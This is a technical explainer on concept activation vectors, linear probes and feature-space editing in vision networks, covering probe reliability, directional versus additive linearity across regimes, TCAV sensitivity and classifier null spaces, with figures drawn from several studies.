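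The restriction also increases random error when the imbalance is severe. Out of 100 smiling faces, only ten would have a faint watermark. The difference between the means of 90 and 10 images has as much random error as it would with 18 images on each side. If bold watermarks and smiles always occurred together, no class would contain both bold and faint watermarks, so no difference could be computed within a class. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the repair method that most consistently improved performance added generated counterfactual images to the training data and did not use a CAV.

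### What a probe's accuracy proves

Researchers often judge a CAV by how accurately its probe sorts images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined how reliable this measure is. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, they trained a probe on ResNet50's features for 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified all its training images correctly.

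That was almost inevitable. At ResNet50's usual image size, the layer they chose has 100,352 coordinates. A probe that fits 100 images has to satisfy 100 equations of the form

v · φ(x_i) = t_i

with 100,352 unknown weights. As long as no image's features are a weighted sum of the others', a solution exists for any labels whatsoever. One could label the images by tossing a coin and still find a perfect probe.

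Accuracy on new images is more informative. It averaged 81%, against 50% for guessing, so the probes were detecting something that occurs with the objects. But a "horse" probe might have been detecting pastures rather than horses. To test this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran each probe on images without its object until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them, then used those 50 images as the positive examples for a second probe. Although the second probes were trained without any images of their objects, they still reached an average accuracy of 74%. Their vectors had an average cosine of 0.62 with those of the original probes. By comparison, the cosine between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

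Part of that similarity comes from the procedure, because the first probe picked the examples for the second. Some of what the two probes share is also relevant to recognizing dogs. The images that passed for dogs seemed to do so partly because they showed other living animals, and looking like an animal is a fair part of looking like a dog. Still, seven percentage points is a very small gap between a probe trained on images of its object and one trained without them.

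A more direct test replaced the background of every test image with a random scene that didn't contain the object. The trained probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, and the difference of means fell from 80% to 54%. Some of the loss may be because cut-out objects on strange backgrounds look artificial. But probes trained on outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%. They were the least accurate on ordinary images and the most accurate on altered ones, so choosing a probe by its accuracy on ordinary images would have ruled out the ones that did best when the background changed.

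Unlike the difference of means, the trained probes improved with more examples. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass and one shows a beach, the average contains 99% of the grass, and a second beach picture would barely change it. A probe can reduce its weight on grass until it classifies the beach picture correctly, as in the example with old and young men.

A trained probe works less well in practice than in that example, which had only two coordinates and a known covariance. With 100 images and 100,352 coordinates, a probe can fit the beach picture in many other ways, such as by putting weight on the sand. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that with only ten training images, trained probes and differences of means gave almost the same vectors. A probe can therefore make up for some mismatch, but only if the sets contain many exceptions, and anyone who has them could also use them to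 balance the sets.

### The images without the concept

A CAV also depends on the images that don't show the concept. Even a meaningless set of images yields a CAV when compared with random images, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They kept only concepts that gave consistent results.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly the variation between such runs shrinks as the number of random images, N, grows. For a difference of means, the variance falls in proportion to 1/N. They proved that the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls at the same rate, provided that N is large and the vector converges. They found the same rate in experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, for image classifiers and for models of text and tabular data. In their comparison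 on tabular data, the difference of means varied least for a given amount of computing time, and they recommend it to anyone who needs a stable direction.

A stable direction can still be wrong. If most of the pictures of stripes show zebras on grassland, the vector will also encode grass, however many random images the researcher adds.

A deliberate choice of comparison images changes what the vector represents. To isolate stripes, Kim and colleagues also compared striped textures with dotted and meshed ones, so that whatever all the textures have in common cancels out. They call the resulting vector a relative CAV.

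Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison images can also cause problems. They adapted a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and trained CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images of each. With random images for comparison, the probes were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the CAV for regular blood vessel structures was now slightly similar to the one for irregular structures, with a cosine of 0.11, while its cosine with every other concept was zero or negative.

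Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because both CAVs used the same comparison images, and geometry supports this explanation. If the means of the "regular", "irregular" and "absent" images were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two vectors from the "absent" corner would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, even if regular and irregular vessels had nothing in common. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the CAVs don't represent the concepts they are named after. A milder reading is possible, since both kinds of image show blood vessels and a vector for either should partly mean "vessels present". If the researcher wants a vector for regularity, subtracting the irregular vector from the regular one would remove that shared part.

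Some overlaps between concepts remain whichever images are chosen. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine was slightly positive. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. No picture in that last collection shows one property without the other, so neither a probe nor an average can separate them.

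### Probes that depend on position

A probe trained on a flattened feature map has a separate weight for every channel at every position. Nicolson and colleagues made the effect visible by folding the CAV back into a grid and computing the length of the list of weights at each position p:

S(p) = √( Σ v_c(p)² )

where the sum runs over the channels c. When red shapes could appear anywhere in the synthetic pictures, S was about the same across the grid. This was true of the average over repeated runs, though single CAVs could be uneven. When the red shapes in the examples were all on the left, S was high on the left and close to zero on the right. The same happened with ImageNet photographs in which the experimenters had greyed out everything except the edges or the middle. A vector labelled "striped" can therefore mean "striped on the left" if that is where the examples had their stripes.

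In the melanoma network, S was highest in the centre for all the medical features, which makes sense because the photographs are centred on the lesion. For dark borders (black strips along the edge of some photographs), S was high mainly at the top. Nicolson and colleagues retrained the dark-border CAVs on randomly flipped images, so that borders were equally likely on opposite sides. The probes became more accurate, but S remained nearly as lopsided, so some of the unevenness evidently came from the network rather than from the examples.

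Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The probes relied on the corners much less when the researchers gave each channel the same weight at every position, which is equivalent to training on channel averages. (For a difference of means, averaging the finished vector over positions gives the same result.) This change raised the trained probes' accuracy from 83% to 85% on ordinary images and from 55% to 57% on images with replaced backgrounds. The gain was small because averaging removes only information about where the sky or grass is, and the sky and grass still affect the channel averages.

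## What must be true of the network?

Spatial alignment, matched sets and trained probes can help a researcher estimate a semantic direction only if the network already has one. If growing a beard changes the network's features differently for different men, no single vector describes the change, however good the examples are. Upchurch and colleagues expected a single vector to be enough because bearded and shaven faces should be linearly separable, but that inference can fail, as a small example shows.

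### Separable groups without a shared direction

Suppose a collection contains men facing the camera and men in profile. These are two regimes, or visually distinct groups of images in which the same concept appears. Growing a beard moves the features of a man facing the camera from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and those of a man in profile from (0, 0) to (0, 1). (Another coordinate could record the pose.) The line x + y = 0.5 perfectly separates the shaven men from the bearded men. The line's normal, the vector at right angles to it, is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from each of the true changes (a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71).

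If half the men are in profile, the attribute vector is (0.5, 0.5), which points the same way as the normal. Adding it to a shaven man facing the camera puts him at (0.5, 0.5), on the bearded side of the line, but a real beard would put him at (1, 0). The edit makes half of the right change and half of a change that only suits a man in profile.

Separability demands very little of the individual changes. Suppose a boundary v · φ + b = 0 has a shaven man x on its negative side and the same man with a beard, x′, on its positive side. Subtracting one score from the other gives

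v · (φ(x′) − φ(x)) > 0

The change must therefore be less than 90 degrees from v, and any such angle is small enough. With m regimes whose changes are equally long and at right angles to one another, the best v has a cosine of 1/√m with each of them, which is 0.5 for four regimes and 0.1 for a hundred. The same formula applies to moustaches scattered over P positions, because in a flattened feature map, men with their mouths at position 5 and men with their mouths at position 6 are separate regimes. Spatial alignment merges them into one.

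In an experiment by Gardner and colleagues, crossing the classifier's boundary wasn't enough to make a face look older. They trained a linear classifier on the VGG features of the 2,000 most and 2,000 least senior-looking faces in their collection. They edited photographs in two ways, once with Deep Manifold Traversal and once by searching for tiny pixel changes that would shift the classifier's output by a similar amount. The classifier labeled both kinds of edited photograph as showing old people with complete confidence, but only those edited with Deep Manifold Traversal looked older.

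Separability is also weak evidence that a network has learned anything about beards. A probe with enough coordinates can fit arbitrary labels. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, add that even random weights can be enough, because a linear readout can recover almost any smooth property of the input from sufficiently many random features.

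A simulation demonstrated this. Two hidden numbers determined each input, and a linear readout could recover both almost perfectly from a network with random weights once its layer had about 100 units. But only about 20% of the variation in the features of wide random networks was a linear function of the two numbers. In a network trained to output the numbers, it was 78%, or 99% with a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, the trained network's features lay on a flat sheet. The random network's features lay on a saddle-shaped surface, where moving far in a straight line means leaving the surface.

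An attribute that accounts for little of the variation between photographs can still have a good direction for editing. Facial hair might account for 1% of the variation and still add the same vector to every face. The vector would be harder to estimate, because the other 99% would act as noise. Whether the vector is the same for every face is a separate question, and answering it requires a definition of "the same".

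### Directional and additive linearity

Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish two definitions. A property has directional linearity if there is a single vector v such that, for every counterfactual pair x and x′,

φ(x′) − φ(x) = αv

where α can differ from pair to pair. Additive linearity, which the earlier calculations with uneven sets assumed, requires the same change every time:

φ(x′) − φ(x) = v

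If adding a beard changes three men's features by (3, 0), (1.5, 0) and (6, 0), the beard is directional but not additive. If it changes two men's features by (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is neither. For editing, α should also be positive, since otherwise the vector that adds a beard to one man would remove a beard from another.

Directional linearity is enough if the editor adjusts the strength for each photograph. The average of many changes α_i v is their average strength times v, so the attribute vector from counterfactual pairs still points in the direction of v. Using the same strength for every photograph requires additive linearity.

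The gap between the definitions closes if other properties are directional too. Suppose that beards and age both are, and that their vectors aren't parallel. A young shaven man can become an old bearded one by growing the beard first or by ageing first. Both routes end at the same features, so

α₁v_beard + β₂v_old = β₁v_old + α₂v_beard

Here α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the beard's effect on the young man and the old man, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of ageing's effect on the shaven man and the bearded man. Rearranging gives (α₁ − α₂)v_beard = (β₁ − β₂)v_old. If v_beard and v_old aren't parallel, both brackets must be zero, so the beard adds the same vector at either age. If the beard's effect instead grows or shrinks with age, at least one of the two properties isn't directional.

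### A test on 46 networks

No real network satisfies either definition exactly. In October 2026, Sonthalia and colleagues measured how close 46 vision encoders (networks that turn images into features) come to directional linearity. Some were ordinary classifiers, such as ResNet-50. Others were trained to match images to their captions (CLIP and SigLIP), compare views of unlabelled images (DINO) or fill in hidden patches (masked autoencoders). The study did not include VGG, and it used only each network's final features. Convolutional networks had averaged out position in these features, so spatial alignment mattered much less than in the early editing methods.

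The test covered ten kinds of change, each in several regimes. The regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots for the change from two to three, faces and hands for ageing, and four styles of picture, including photographs and sketches, for dog to horse. The other seven changes came from MIT-States, a collection of photographs of things in different conditions, such as clean and dirty kitchens, carpets, pools and rooms.

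The experimenters had no true counterfactual pairs, so they made approximate ones. Within a regime, they took the same number of images from before and after the change, such as 100 handwritten twos and 100 handwritten threes. A program then matched each two with a different three to minimize the total distance between partners in feature space, which tends to pair digits in similar handwriting. This matching leaves the mean difference unchanged, as the pairing identity implies, but makes the individual differences less noisy.

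The experimenters then calculated the direction consistency, which is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the direction estimated from the other pairs:

Δ_k = φ(x′_k) − φ(x_k)

v_−k = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} Δ_j

DC = (1/n) Σ cos(Δ_k, v_−k)

Leaving out pair k prevents its difference from being compared with itself. If 30 differences were equally long and all at right angles to one another, they would share no direction, but each would still have a cosine of 1/√30, or about 0.18, with an average that included it. The formula above gives 0.

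To test whether a direction carries over to another regime, the experimenters estimated it from all the pairs in one regime and took its average cosine with the differences between paired images in the other. For a baseline, they used random pairs of images from all the regimes for that concept instead. They counted a direction as detectable if its cosines were significantly higher than the baseline after correcting for the number of tests.

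| Change | Detectable within a regime | Detectable across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe → unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 → 3 | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
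| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The 52.2% depends heavily on the choice of concepts. More than nine-tenths of the 13,984 tests across regimes involved the seven MIT-States changes, which had up to ten regimes each and therefore many pairs of regimes. Giving all ten changes equal weight would raise the figure to 67%. The differences between the rows are more informative. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that dogs, horses and age transfer well because the visual cues stay the same. A sketched horse still has the shape of a horse, and old hands have wrinkles, as old faces do, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such cue.

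### Detectable but far from parallel

The networks also differed greatly. For the change from two to three, a supervised vision transformer (one trained as a classifier) had consistencies of 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes. Between regimes, it failed 8 of the 12 tests, and the cosines in the other four were only 0.03 to 0.05. For the change from clean to dirty, it failed 11 of 12. A CLIP model passed every test for two to three, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.29 between regimes, and failed only one for clean to dirty.

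Even 0.29 is low, partly because the pairs are approximate. The paired digits still differ in handwriting, so no direction could match their differences perfectly. If the unwanted part of each difference is random, it lowers the cosines within and between regimes by about the same factor. Dividing the between-regime cosine by the within-regime cosine therefore gives a rough estimate of how well the two regimes' directions agree.

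In CLIP, the direction from dots had a cosine of 0.29 with the differences for spheres, while the consistency within spheres was 0.72. The ratio is 0.40, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, so CLIP's directions for "one more dot" and "one more sphere" overlap but are far from parallel. In the supervised transformer, the ratio is 0.05/0.46, which corresponds to about 84 degrees, so the two directions are nearly at right angles, as in the example with the two poses.

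A direction can be detectable but much too weak for editing. If a vector has a cosine of c with the true change, an edit along it removes at most a fraction c² of the squared error, which is 16% for a cosine of 0.40 and about 1% for 0.11. A failed test also doesn't prove that the directions are unrelated. The MIT-States changes had only 30 images per condition in each regime, so the tests could easily have missed small cosines.

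Across the 46 models, those with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions between them. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 across the ten changes. Sonthalia and colleagues see this as a sign that separate representations gradually merge as models improve, though they make no causal claim. Some of the correlation may arise simply because a model whose features contain less irrelevant detail has less noisy differences, which raises the cosines both within and between regimes. The ratio of the two would therefore be a better test of merging.

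Captions could explain some of CLIP's advantage, because people use the word "three" for both fingers and digits, but they can't explain all of it. In a masked autoencoder, which learns without captions or labels, the clean-to-dirty directions for kitchens and rooms had cosines of about 0.6, much higher than in CLIP. The autoencoder did poorly on most of the number tests, though. Perhaps its features mainly reflected a simple visual difference that accompanied dirt in both kinds of room, such as light or clutter.

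The measure has a weakness, which is that a direction can be consistent for the wrong reason. If people photograph dirty kitchens in worse light, every difference between the clean and dirty images includes the same change in lighting, and that change will make the direction consistent. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are only approximate and that their conclusions are limited to the concepts they studied.

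They did check that the directions could be put to use. They took a direction from one regime and used it to classify images from another, assigning an image to "after the change" if

(φ(x) − μ) · v > 0

where μ is the midpoint of the new regime, estimated from five images of each kind. Accuracy was higher in models whose directions agreed better between regimes. This supports the claim that the shared part of the directions has something to do with the concept. But as the smeared moustache vector showed, a vector that sorts images well can still be useless for editing.

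### Taking a direction away from the faces it came from

A beard vector from aligned portraits comes from a single regime. The tests within regimes suggest that it should point in roughly the right direction for other portraits of the same kind. Whether it also does so for paintings, cartoons or faces in profile depends largely on whether beards look the same in those images.

Ageing is encouraging, since 87 of the 92 tests between faces and hands succeeded. But those tests used final features without a grid of positions. Deep Feature Interpolation uses flattened feature maps, where a vector computed from faces would add wrinkles at the coordinates for foreheads and the corners of eyes. In a photograph of a hand, those coordinates might fall on a thumb or the background.

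A change of style alone can weaken a direction. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes with four people and two animals in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, and varied the layouts in the same way in both. They trained linear probes to predict the positions of the people and animals from DINOv3's features, averaged over the image. The average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 in the style used to train the probes and 0.65 in the other. For an untrained copy of the network, the figures were 0.51 and 0.23. DINOv3 had evidently learned something about position that didn't depend on style, but the probes also relied on information that did.

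Each style's mean features had to be subtracted before the probes were tested on the other style, because the difference in style would otherwise have shifted every prediction. The raw predictions were also on the wrong scale. After rescaling, the probes explained only 16% of the variation in position when transferred one way between the styles and 31% the other way. An edit's direction and strength would therefore both need checking again in a new style.

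Mixing regimes in the example sets doesn't solve the problem, as the two-tipped nose showed. Upchurch and colleagues in effect kept to one regime by restricting the examples to the photograph's nearest neighbours. A researcher who wants to use a vector in a new regime could make a few pairs there and measure the cosines between the vector and the new pairs' differences, then divide by the cosines of those differences with one another. If the ratio is low, the new regime needs its own vector.

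### What the training images must supply

In early experiments on editing faces, Upchurch and colleagues got better results from VGG-19, which was trained on ImageNet, than from VGG-Face, a similar network trained to recognise people. They suggest that the richness of ImageNet was important, but they give no figures, and the two networks differed in their task as well as their training images. Training a network to recognise the same man with and without a beard favours final features that the beard hardly affects, whereas training it to name objects such as dogs and fire engines does not.

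Gardner and colleagues' explanation for the blue sky in their night-time city also relied on what the training task requires. *Noise or Signal* (2020) provides evidence against a strong version of this explanation, in which an object classifier discards the background altogether. It reports that image classifiers can identify objects from the background alone, and that they make mistakes when the background suggests the wrong class. The experimenters measured this dependence by placing cut-out objects on either backgrounds from the same class or random backgrounds, then comparing accuracy.

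The features that Gardner and colleagues used also included conv3_1, a layer from which Gatys and colleagues could reconstruct a picture almost perfectly, so it must have recorded the colour of the sky. A more likely explanation is that the sky contributed too little to the difference between day and night. Clear sky has few edges and little texture, so many filters barely respond to it, and the penalty on large shifts favours changes where the two sets differ most. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on these pictures.

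It is also unclear how much information networks generally lose in training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes a disagreement over whether networks suppress information irrelevant to their task or just don't use it. Earlier work had found that untrained networks provide useful features for classification and for filling in missing parts of images. VGG-19 may therefore have features for beards partly because nothing in its training removed them.

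The network must also arrange the information it keeps along consistent directions. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied when this happens. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch on simple images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, and controlled which combinations appeared during training. For example, a network might see red squares and blue circles but no blue squares.

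More images of the same combinations hardly helped. With three values for each property and each value appearing in only one combination, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen. Their accuracy dropped by 60 to 80 percentage points on new ones, even with four times as many training images. More varied combinations did help. To find out why, the experimenters checked how well a sum of one vector per property could reproduce the features:

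φ(blue square) ≈ u_blue + u_square

This is additive linearity again, because changing red to blue adds u_blue − u_red for every shape. R² is the share of the variation that such sums explain.

| Share of combinations in training | Properties recoverable by a linear probe | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Less than 80% accuracy | Little | About chance |
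| 25–75% | About 100% accuracy | Beginning to appear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% accuracy | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The middle row is a direct counterexample to the argument from separability. These networks had learned features from which a linear probe could read both properties perfectly, but the properties did not yet add up. (The experimenters trained these probes on all the combinations, including those that the network itself had never seen.)

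If the features are exactly additive, very few combinations are enough. For example, the features of a blue square are those of a red square plus those of a blue circle minus those of a red circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value can be enough for a linear classifier to get every other combination right, if the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent.

ImageNet is unlikely to contain three-quarters of all combinations of visible properties. Most noun-adjective pairings never occur even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. The experiments also gave the networks labels for both properties, whereas VGG-19 had no labels for beards or age. They therefore support the idea that variety matters, but do not show that ImageNet has enough of it. Successful face edits may need much less variety, because frontal portraits of similar men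 cover only a small part of feature space.

### When are linear directions unavoidable?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, published in February 2026 by the same three researchers, proves the converse. Under some strong assumptions, a network's features must be additive if they allow compositional generalisation, which means recognising familiar properties in new combinations.

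The theorem concerns k yes-or-no properties, which give 2^k combinations, with one feature vector for each combination. The network stays fixed. For each property, gradient descent trains a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss on a subset of the combinations. The theorem has two versions. In one, the subset can be any that contains one more than half of the combinations. In the other, it contains a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single property.

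The features must then meet three conditions. Every combination needs a region of feature space where all the classifiers would identify it correctly (divisibility). The classifiers must be right about all 2^k combinations, whichever permitted subset they learned from (transferability). And classifiers trained on different permitted subsets must assign the same probabilities to every image (stability). If all this holds, the features have the form

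φ(c) = u_1,c₁ + u_2,c₂ + … + u_k,c_k

where c_i is the value of property i. The changes for different properties are also orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles:

(u_i,1 − u_i,0) · (u_j,1 − u_j,0) = 0 for i ≠ j

A small example shows why the right angles are necessary. Suppose a young shaven man is at (0, 0), a beard always adds (1, 0) and old age always adds (1, 1). The features are additive, but the two changes are only 45 degrees apart. When a linear boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent eventually approaches the one with the widest margin. Training a beard classifier on the young shaven man, the young bearded man and the old bearded man gives the boundary x = 0.5. The old shaven man is at (1, 1), so the classifier wrongly labels him as bearded. Training on the old shaven man instead of the old bearded man gives the boundary x − y = 0.5, which classifies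 all four men correctly.

If old age adds (0, 1) instead, both subsets give the boundary x = 0.5, and both classifiers are always right. When the only old man has a beard, the examples are still poorly matched, and their difference of means, (1, 0.5), includes half of the ageing change. But the trained classifier's weights point exactly along (1, 0). With ideal features, a probe trained on only three poorly matched images could therefore fully correct for the mismatch. The probes that relied on backgrounds and image corners evidently had much less orderly features.

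The proof that the features must be additive also uses the widest margin. Under the three conditions, the beard classifier must give every bearded man the same score and every shaven man the same lower score. For each man, some permitted subset includes him as the only shaven example. In that subset, the shortest line from him to the bearded examples must end at his own bearded counterpart. That line is parallel to the classifier's weights, and the fixed difference in scores determines its length. Since stability requires the same weights for every subset, growing a beard must add the same vector to every man's features.

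Conversely, additive features with changes at right angles guarantee compositional generalisation in this setting. But VGG-19 can name objects without meeting the three conditions, so the theorem doesn't prove that it has a direction for beards. The stability condition is especially strict because it rules out even small changes in probability between permitted subsets. The researchers suggest replacing it with an approximate version. They also note that in practice a network learns its features from one dataset, whereas the theorem assumes that the features stay fixed and only the classifiers are retrained.

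Researchers measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models fit the predicted geometry, using images in which properties such as shape, size and position varied systematically. To exclude unrelated information, they kept only the part of the features that linear probes for those properties used. Sums of one component per property explained 40% to 60% of the variation in that part, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between changes in the same property was about 0.53 to 0.55. Between changes in different properties, it was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

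The models with more additive features were also better at recognising new combinations after the probes had learned from 10% of the combinations. This is what we would expect from the theorem, but a correlation between models can't show that additivity caused the better results. The survey didn't include any networks trained only to name objects. The closest evidence for those is the supervised transformer, whose directions for dots and spheres are nearly perpendicular.

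## Does the classifier use the direction?

A network can have a consistent direction for beards without using it to name objects. A beard is readable if a probe can tell from the features whether a man has one. It is editable if shifting the features along a vector and inverting them into an image gives the same man with a beard. The classifier uses the beard if adding one, without changing anything else in the picture, would change the class scores.

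A direction can detect a property without being able to edit it, as with the smeared moustache vector, which detected every moustache but couldn't draw one in the right place. Even when a direction can edit a property, the classifier may not use that property. The features in conv3_1 determine a photograph almost completely, so they must differ between a bearded man and a shaven one, whatever the later layers do with that difference. A program that matches those features can draw a beard even if the beard affects none of the thousand object scores.

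### A cue that a network records and then drops

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained ten VGG-16 networks to classify photographs of skin lesions. They inserted a microscope lens into a share of the melanoma photographs, ranging from 0% for one network to 90% for another. The 0% network never saw a lens in training, so it can't have learned to treat one as a sign of melanoma. They then tested it on photographs in which lenses and melanomas often occurred together. A linear probe on its last layers still gave a positive result for the lens, and the probe's score rose with the correlation between lenses and melanomas, to as much as 12% of the total for all 18 artefacts and classes. The probe was probably detecting melanomas, which almost always came with a lens at the highest correlation (0.94).

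ICON, their alternative, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the one more strongly linked to the features. By this measure, in the network trained with lenses on 0% of the melanomas, the lens was present in the early layers, faded about four layers before the output and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. In a network trained with lenses on 40% of the melanomas, the lens kept a large share up to the output. Across the ten networks, its share at the output rose from about zero to 43%.

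The rule for dividing up the overlap is a convention, and ICON analyzes the features without changing them, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests. They ran such a test on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%.

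### Raising a score without ageing the face

A score can also change while the picture looks the same. In the ageing experiment from the last section, an adversarial search for tiny pixel changes raised the age classifier's score about as much as Deep Manifold Traversal did, but only the traversed faces looked older. Gardner and colleagues had made the scores comparable by adjusting the penalty on the size of the pixel changes.

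Small pixel changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. A colour photograph of 250 by 250 pixels has 187,500 values. Suppose raising any one value by one brightness level, out of 255, moves the classifier's score by 0.001, up for some values and down for others. Shifting every value by one level in whichever direction raises the score adds 187.5 to it. Random shifts would mostly cancel and typically change the score by only about 0.4.

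The adversarial search has to change only one number, the classifier's score. The traversal compares the features with those of thousands of real faces, so it has to make many features more like those of old people.

The experiment shows that a classifier's confidence is poor evidence that an edit has worked. The adversarial method penalised large changes and therefore favoured invisible ones, so the experiment doesn't show that raising a score always leaves the picture looking the same. The traversed faces had also gone through feature inversion, whose smoothing term suppresses pixel noise. Gardner and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and collected no ratings from other people.

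Gardner and colleagues measured the output of their separate age classifier, not VGG-19's thousand object scores, so their result doesn't show that VGG-19 uses age to name objects.

### Measuring a class score's sensitivity

Kim and colleagues developed CAVs to test whether a class score depends on a concept. They take a tiny step along the CAV and measure how fast the score changes. Write h_k for the function that the remaining layers compute, from the features φ(x) to the score for class k, and let v be a CAV of length 1. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

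S_k(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(φ(x) + εv) − h_k(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(φ(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score rises with each feature. The TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of pictures in class k for which S_k(x) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept generally raises the class score, one near 0 means the concept generally lowers the class score, and one near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

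Suppose that in every picture of a suit, the score for "suit" falls by 0.1 for each unit of facial hair and rises by 0.5 for each unit of age. The gradient is then (−0.1, 0.5). Growing a beard moves the features along (1, 0), so the true sensitivity is −0.1 in every picture, and the TCAV score is 0. The attribute vector from the first small example was (3, 1), because the bearded men were slightly older. At length 1 it is (0.95, 0.32), which gives a sensitivity of

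0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

This is positive in every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. An error of 18 degrees has made a concept that always counts against suits appear to always count in their favour. Such an error does the most harm when the class depends strongly on the unwanted property and only weakly on the intended one.

The TCAV score also ignores the size of the sensitivity, so 0.001 counts as much as 5. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features just before it, so the gradient with respect to those features is the same for every picture. The TCAV score for those features can therefore only be 0 or 1, which makes even a meaningless vector look decisive.

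Kim and colleagues use their repeated training runs to test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, this test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras. But it can't remove errors caused by something in the concept pictures, such as the grass behind the zebras.

The CAV depends on the examples, so *α-TCAV* (2026) treats it as a random vector, which makes the sensitivity random too. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that the choice of pictures without the concept is rather arbitrary, and describes attacks that aim to push the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. The score also depends on the kind of probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used different kinds to compute TCAV scores for "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the scores rose and fell together across classes but differed in size. Giving each channel the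 same weight at every position brought the scores closer to 0.5 and reduced the peaks for related classes such as primates.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose cues they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see how well each network could classify from the object alone. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the object were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both measures rose as the captions became less reliable. This supports TCAV as a measure of what a classifier uses, though only for large differences between two obvious cues.

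In another test, Kim and colleagues altered a noise image and an ordinary photograph so that a network classified them as zebras with 100% and 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for stripes were distributed differently from those for real zebras. A network can therefore give two images almost the same class score while responding differently to stripes in each.

A derivative describes the effect of only a tiny step along the beard vector, but adding a real beard is a large step. If a filter's total input is well below zero, it outputs zero, and a tiny step doesn't change that. A full step might activate the filter and change the class score.

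### Directions that leave every score unchanged

For the last layer there is an exact answer, because its scores are weighted sums. Suppose a classifier has three features, a, b and c, and computes the scores

cat = a + b
fire engine = b + c

Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) changes all three features but neither score. For example, features of (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) both give 5 for "cat" and 4 for "fire engine". If W is the table of weights, the vectors n with Wn = 0 form the null space of the layer. Moving the features along a direction in this space never changes the scores, so the classifier can't use that direction.

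VGG-19 turns 4,096 features into 1,000 scores, so its null space has at least 3,096 dimensions. A random vector would have about 76% of its squared length there. Finding the same share for a beard vector computed from these features wouldn't suggest that the network ignores beards any more than a random direction.

*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, CVPR 2026) examines what these directions represent. The method splits an image's features into a part that affects the scores and a part in the null space, then removes the null part. In the small example, removing the null part (2, −2, 2) from (4, 1, 3) leaves (2, 3, 1). A linear map, called a translator, converts the features before and after removal into CLIP's feature space. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so the change can be described in words.

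Yadid and colleagues used two scores to measure the effect of the removal. The image score is the angle between the translated features before and after the removal, and it measures how much the content changes overall. The attribute score is the change in the angle between the translated features and a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish". They argue that a good classifier should have a high image score and a low attribute score for the correct class. Its null space would then contain things like background and colour, and little that helps to identify the object.

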